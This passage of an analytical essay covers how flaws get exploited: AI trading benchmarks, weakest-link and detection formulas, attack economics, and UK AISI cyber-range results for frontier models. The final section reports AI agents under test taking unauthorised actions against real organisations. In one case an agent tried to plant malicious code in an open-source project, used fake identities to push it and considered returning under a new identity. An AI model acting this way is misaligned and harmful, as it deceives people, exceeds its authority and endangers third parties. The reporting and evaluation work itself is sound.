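| Gain from correcting the error | Yes, trading corrects it | Mainly through bounties and wages | Rarely, since closing a loophole ends the profit | Mainly through wages and research grants |
| Quick feedback | For simple price gaps, but not for predictors | Often within minutes | Often takes years | Quick for a test, slow for a new design |
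| Low barriers | For buying, but less so for short selling | For open-source code | No, expert advice is expensive | No, attackers and testers need equipment and access |

Markets differ most clearly from the other systems in that traders profit by correcting the errors they exploit. Each trader who uses a price gap leaves less of it for the next. A tax shelter can save its hundredth user as much as its first, until the authorities respond. Similarly, when more banks used regulatory arbitrage by moving loans into conduits, the advantage for the next bank didn't shrink the way a price gap does.

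Exploiting a software flaw doesn't use it up either, and attackers have a reason to keep it secret so that it stays open. Bug bounties only partly solve this, because they often pay much less than a thief could take and the finder can't make anyone install the patch. Sensors do worse on nearly every condition. For example, someone who knows that the civil GPS signal lacks authentication can't fix that by trading.

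### AI traders

If AI systems could find many errors that human traders miss, they should be able to make money in live markets. Some tests look promising. In *StockBench* (2025), most AI agents beat the 0.4% return from buying and holding shares over four months, and several earned more than 2%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents trading shares and cryptocurrency in real time often did better than buying and holding, but no agent was consistently the best. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which covered 50 days of live trading, agents that did well in one market didn't necessarily do well in another, and high scores on general AI tests didn't reliably lead to better trading.

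These periods are too short to separate skill from luck. Suppose a strategy beats the market by an average of $\mu$ a year, and the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average becomes twice as large as its standard error only after about $(2\sigma/\mu)^2$ years. With an advantage of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 15%, that takes 36 years. A four-month test could reliably detect only an advantage of at least about 52% a year. StockBench's agents also had smaller maximum losses than the buy-and-hold strategy, but an agent can achieve that just by keeping some money in cash.

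The largest test of LLM trading agents used real money and found that they had no advantage. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in a market of 12 "memecoins", tokens whose value depends mostly on their popularity online. A second group traded from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices. The second group also lost money and did worse than a benchmark based on ordinary traders.

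The agents in the first group all used the same model, Qwen3-235B, in the same market during the same three weeks, so they don't amount to 3,505 independent tests. The model dates from 2025, and a better one might do better. A firm whose AI found a profitable error would have good reason to keep it secret, because rivals who learned of it would trade on it too. The firm's own trades would also shrink the error, whereas the agent that found the Q*bert bug could keep collecting points from it until the game ended.

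## From counting flaws to what an agent can reach

A pricing error shrinks as people exploit it, but most other flaws stay open until a defender closes them. Many people conclude that attackers have a lasting advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders must close them all. This *weakest-link reasoning* explains how a system with very few flaws per part can still be easy to break into.

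Suppose an agent can try $n$ places in a system, such as programs, login pages or employees, and each place has a chance $p$ of offering a flaw that the agent can use. A given place is safe with chance $1-p$. If the places are independent, all of them are safe with chance $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one reachable flaw is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Places to try | $p$ = 0.001 | $p$ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
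| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

When $p$ is small, the result depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of usable flaws. A company that makes every program ten times safer therefore gains nothing if it also starts running ten times as many programs.

### Shared code and layered defences

Flaws in real systems are rarely independent. If a company's 1,000 laptops all run the same version of the same software, either all of them have a given flaw or none do, and the chance of a way in is 0.1%, compared with 63% if the flaws were independent. With ten different versions on 100 laptops each, it is about 1%. The expected number of flawed laptops is one in every case. Shared code makes a way in less likely for any one company, but when there is a flaw, it affects every machine that runs the code, as with WannaCry and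 Log4Shell.

The formula also assumes that one flaw is enough. An attacker who gets control of a Firefox web page process still has to escape the sandbox. If a system has $k$ independent layers, each with $n$ places to try, the chance that every layer has a usable flaw is

$$P_k = \bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]^k$$

If each layer has a 63% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that every layer has one is 25% with three layers and 10% with five. If each layer has a 9.5% chance, three layers bring it below 0.1%. Extra layers therefore help most when each is fairly strong. They help much less when a single failure opens several at once, such as a stolen administrator password that works everywhere.

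Hoepman argues in *weakest link fallacy* that the security of a properly designed system doesn't fail when its weakest link does. In one of his examples, a criminal abuses a card, and the operator adds its number to a blacklist that every card reader downloads. The criminal can keep using the card only until the readers update. The flaw remains, but the loss is usually small enough to accept.

### Success before detection

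The blacklist works because someone notices the abuse, which the weakest-link formula ignores. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance $s$, and defenders catch the agent and shut it out with chance $d$. Otherwise, the agent can try again. Let $P$ now be the chance that the agent succeeds before defenders catch it. After an attempt with neither outcome, the agent is back where it started, so

$$P = s + (1-s-d)P, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P = \frac{s}{s+d}$$

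The average number of attempts before one side wins is $1/(s+d)$. With $s$ = 1%:

| Chance of detection per attempt | Chance that the agent succeeds | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 9% | 9 |
| 50% | 2% | 2 |

In a simulator $d$ is zero, so the agent is certain to succeed in the end, however small $s$ is, provided it isn't zero.

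Detection may therefore matter more than the number of flaws. With $d$ = 10%, doubling the number of equally easy flaws might raise $s$ from 1% to 2%, and the agent's chance of success from 9% to 17%. Removing detection would raise the chance of success to 100%. The difference is even larger for exploits that rarely work. At 1,000 games per second, about the speed of the hide-and-seek training, an agent in a simulator would find a one-in-a-million exploit in about 17 minutes on average. If a bank had the same flaw but caught one attempt in every 1,000, the agent would have only a 0.1% chance of finding the exploit before being caught.

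The formula assumes that the system has a flaw the agent can use, since repeated attempts can't succeed without one. If there is a 63% chance of a reachable flaw and a 9% chance of exploiting it before detection, the agent's overall chance of success is about 6%.

Detection may also fail to end the attack. An agent might return under a new account, and eight separate attempts, each with a 9% chance of success, give it a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders can prevent this if they use the first failed attack to find and close the flaw.

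An agent that practises on a private copy, as it can with curl or a smart contract, gives defenders very few attempts to detect. Detection is most useful for things an outsider can't copy, such as a company's passwords, network and staff, but defenders can also search those privately themselves. Engineers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of their own research platform. AISI found and fixed several problems, including a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

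So far, $d$ has been a chance per attempt, but human defenders often need a certain amount of time to react, regardless of how many attempts the agent makes in it. If the agent makes $r$ attempts per hour and defenders shut out intruders at an average rate of $\delta$ per hour, the agent's chance becomes

$$P = \frac{rs}{rs+\delta}$$

With $s$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 0.1 per hour, an agent succeeds 9% of the time at one attempt per hour, 50% at ten and 91% at 100, without any improvement in skill. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that current AI attack tools are less stealthy but faster, and can go from first access to stealing data within minutes. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour.

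### The economics of the weakest link

The term "weakest link" also has a history in economics. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying round island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection depends on whoever builds least.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies this to computer systems and separates three cases, in which reliability depends on the total effort, the smallest effort (the "weakest link") or the largest effort (the "best shot"). If three people work for 1, 4 and 7 hours, the effective effort is 12 hours in the first case, 1 in the second and 7 in the third. When the total or the best shot counts, people are tempted to leave the work to others. When the weakest link counts, the two people who work longer gain nothing from their extra hours, so they have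 little reason to work them.

Software security involves all of these cases. Finding flaws can be a best-shot problem, because one brilliant researcher can find a flaw for everyone, but it can also depend on the total effort of many ordinary searchers. Patching a company's network is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an intruder can enter through the one office that didn't install the patch.

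Defenders often don't know which route into their system is weakest. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore model this as a repeated game in which the attacker uses the cheapest available route each round, and the defender learns from the attack which route to close. Suppose a break-in earns an attacker $50,000 and there are four routes, which cost the attacker $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000. A defender who can't tell them apart could pay to close all four. A defender who closes each route only after it is attacked will suffer three break-ins and then be safe from this attacker, because the fourth route costs more to use than a break-in earns. Waiting is better if closing the fourth route would cost the defender more than the three break-ins do.

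British banks went through several such rounds with payment cards. When they introduced chip-and-PIN cards, they correctly expected fraud in shops and with stolen cards to fall. But they didn't foresee how quickly criminals would move to places without the new checks, for example by cloning British cards and using them at foreign cash machines.

This strategy depends on surviving each round. A bank can absorb some card fraud and learn from it, but a small lending protocol that loses all its deposits doesn't survive to use what it learned.

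### Why attackers leave most weak targets alone

Most people with bad passwords get through the year without harm, which is hard to explain if one weak link is enough. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that someone who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit on average. A method that would work against one particular person may cost far too much to try on everyone.

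Their example is a bank account that anyone can get into if they know the name of the owner's dog. Suppose this works for one customer in 10,000, and each of those accounts yields $2,000. Across a million customers, the attacker would get into 100 accounts and take $200,000. If finding each dog's name takes $1 of someone's time, the search costs $1 million and the attacker loses $800,000. Although the 100 accounts are easy to get into, their owners are safe because finding them costs more than the attacker would gain.

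This protection depends on the price of labour. In Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment, the AI's work cost about four cents per person. At that price, the search for dogs' names would cost $40,000 and the attacker would make a profit of $160,000. The attacker would break even at 20 cents per customer.

A similar calculation applies to software that few people use. The blogger lucavauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a simple model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues. In the model, an attack earns the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. If each victim is worth $50, an exploit that costs $100,000 needs 2,000 victims to break even. If the cost falls to $1,000, it needs 20, and thousands of niche programs become worth attacking.

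Roth expects the same change. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while other targets mostly faced automated scans. AI agents make it practical to examine an obscure company's custom software, forgotten web addresses and old code. He recommends removing every feature and connection that people don't need, which reduces $n$ rather than $p$.

Cheaper labour probably weakens Florêncio and Herley's answer wherever labour was the main cost. Excluding Binance, the number of cryptocurrency thefts nearly tripled in 2026 while the average amount stolen fell by two thirds, which fits this pattern. CISA also reports numerous incidents involving AI attack tools in the United States. But attackers face other obstacles that AI may not reduce much. Someone who breaks into 100 bank accounts still has to move the money somewhere the banks can't recover it, and rival attackers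 may get to the same accounts first. The bank can also drop security questions about customers' dogs.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures what AI models can reach by giving them a *cyber range*, a simulated network to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Capturing it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

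A chain of 32 steps works like 32 layers. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% success rate at each step to complete the chain in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% to complete it in 60%. A slightly higher success rate per step can therefore double the number of completed attacks. But the real steps can't all have been equally hard. The seven failed attempts in April averaged about 18 steps, while this calculation predicts about 12, so the model probably got stuck at a few difficult steps later in the chain.

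These ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models started with network access and weren't penalized for setting off alerts. For these reasons, AISI wouldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In this respect, the ranges were as forgiving as a walking simulator. If defenders had a 1% chance of stopping the model at each step, a 60% completion rate would fall to about 43%, and with a 5% chance it would fall to about 12%. These detection rates are hypothetical, and a good security team might do much better or worse.

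In December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which includes some automated defences. Security specialists helped design its network, and AISI didn't plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models captured the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

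Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The network was the same for all three models, so its flaws were also there when GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and the two Astra models reached them because they were better at searching.

Zero Energy still leaves out the defenders who matter most in the detection formula, because no person or AI system responded to intrusions. It did run endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for suspicious activity. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had disabled the safeguards that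 normally make these models refuse such tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate on Zero Energy's network could still be as low as about 78%. The larger uncertainty is about other networks, because every run was on the same one. The runs therefore don't show what share of well-secured companies have a flaw that the model could reach. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Cloud services might add security that it lacks, but old systems usually give attackers more ways in.

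Irregular, a company that tests AI models, covers more varied targets in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its tasks used current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference also shows that what an agent can reach can grow quickly. But Irregular chose the tasks, so 63% isn't the share of commercial products the model could break into.

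Based on the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he says the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

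### AI agents that reached real organisations

In 2026 AI agents under test also entered the systems of real organisations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. About half affected an outside party. AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar behaviour in its own July tests, where agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

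These cases confirm that current agents can reach flaws in real organisations, sometimes while working on something else. They also expose a gap in Florêncio and Herley's argument, because an agent trying to finish a test doesn't need to make a profit and may attack an organisation that wouldn't be worth robbing. The maintainer's refusal shows the value of another layer of defence, although the agent considered returning under a new identity.

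We can't use the incidents to estimate how often such an attack would succeed, because we would need to know how many organisations the agents tried to enter and how many kept them out. The disclosures mostly describe cases that somebody noticed. Anthropic took 72 days to detect one of its model's actions, so there may be others that nobody has found.

AISI does give the total number of runs, and 10 of 122 is about 8%. But it had given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rate from later tests that touched no real systems. That rate is how often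 the model attacked simulated projects under AISI's conditions, and a real project might have a maintainer who refuses the code.
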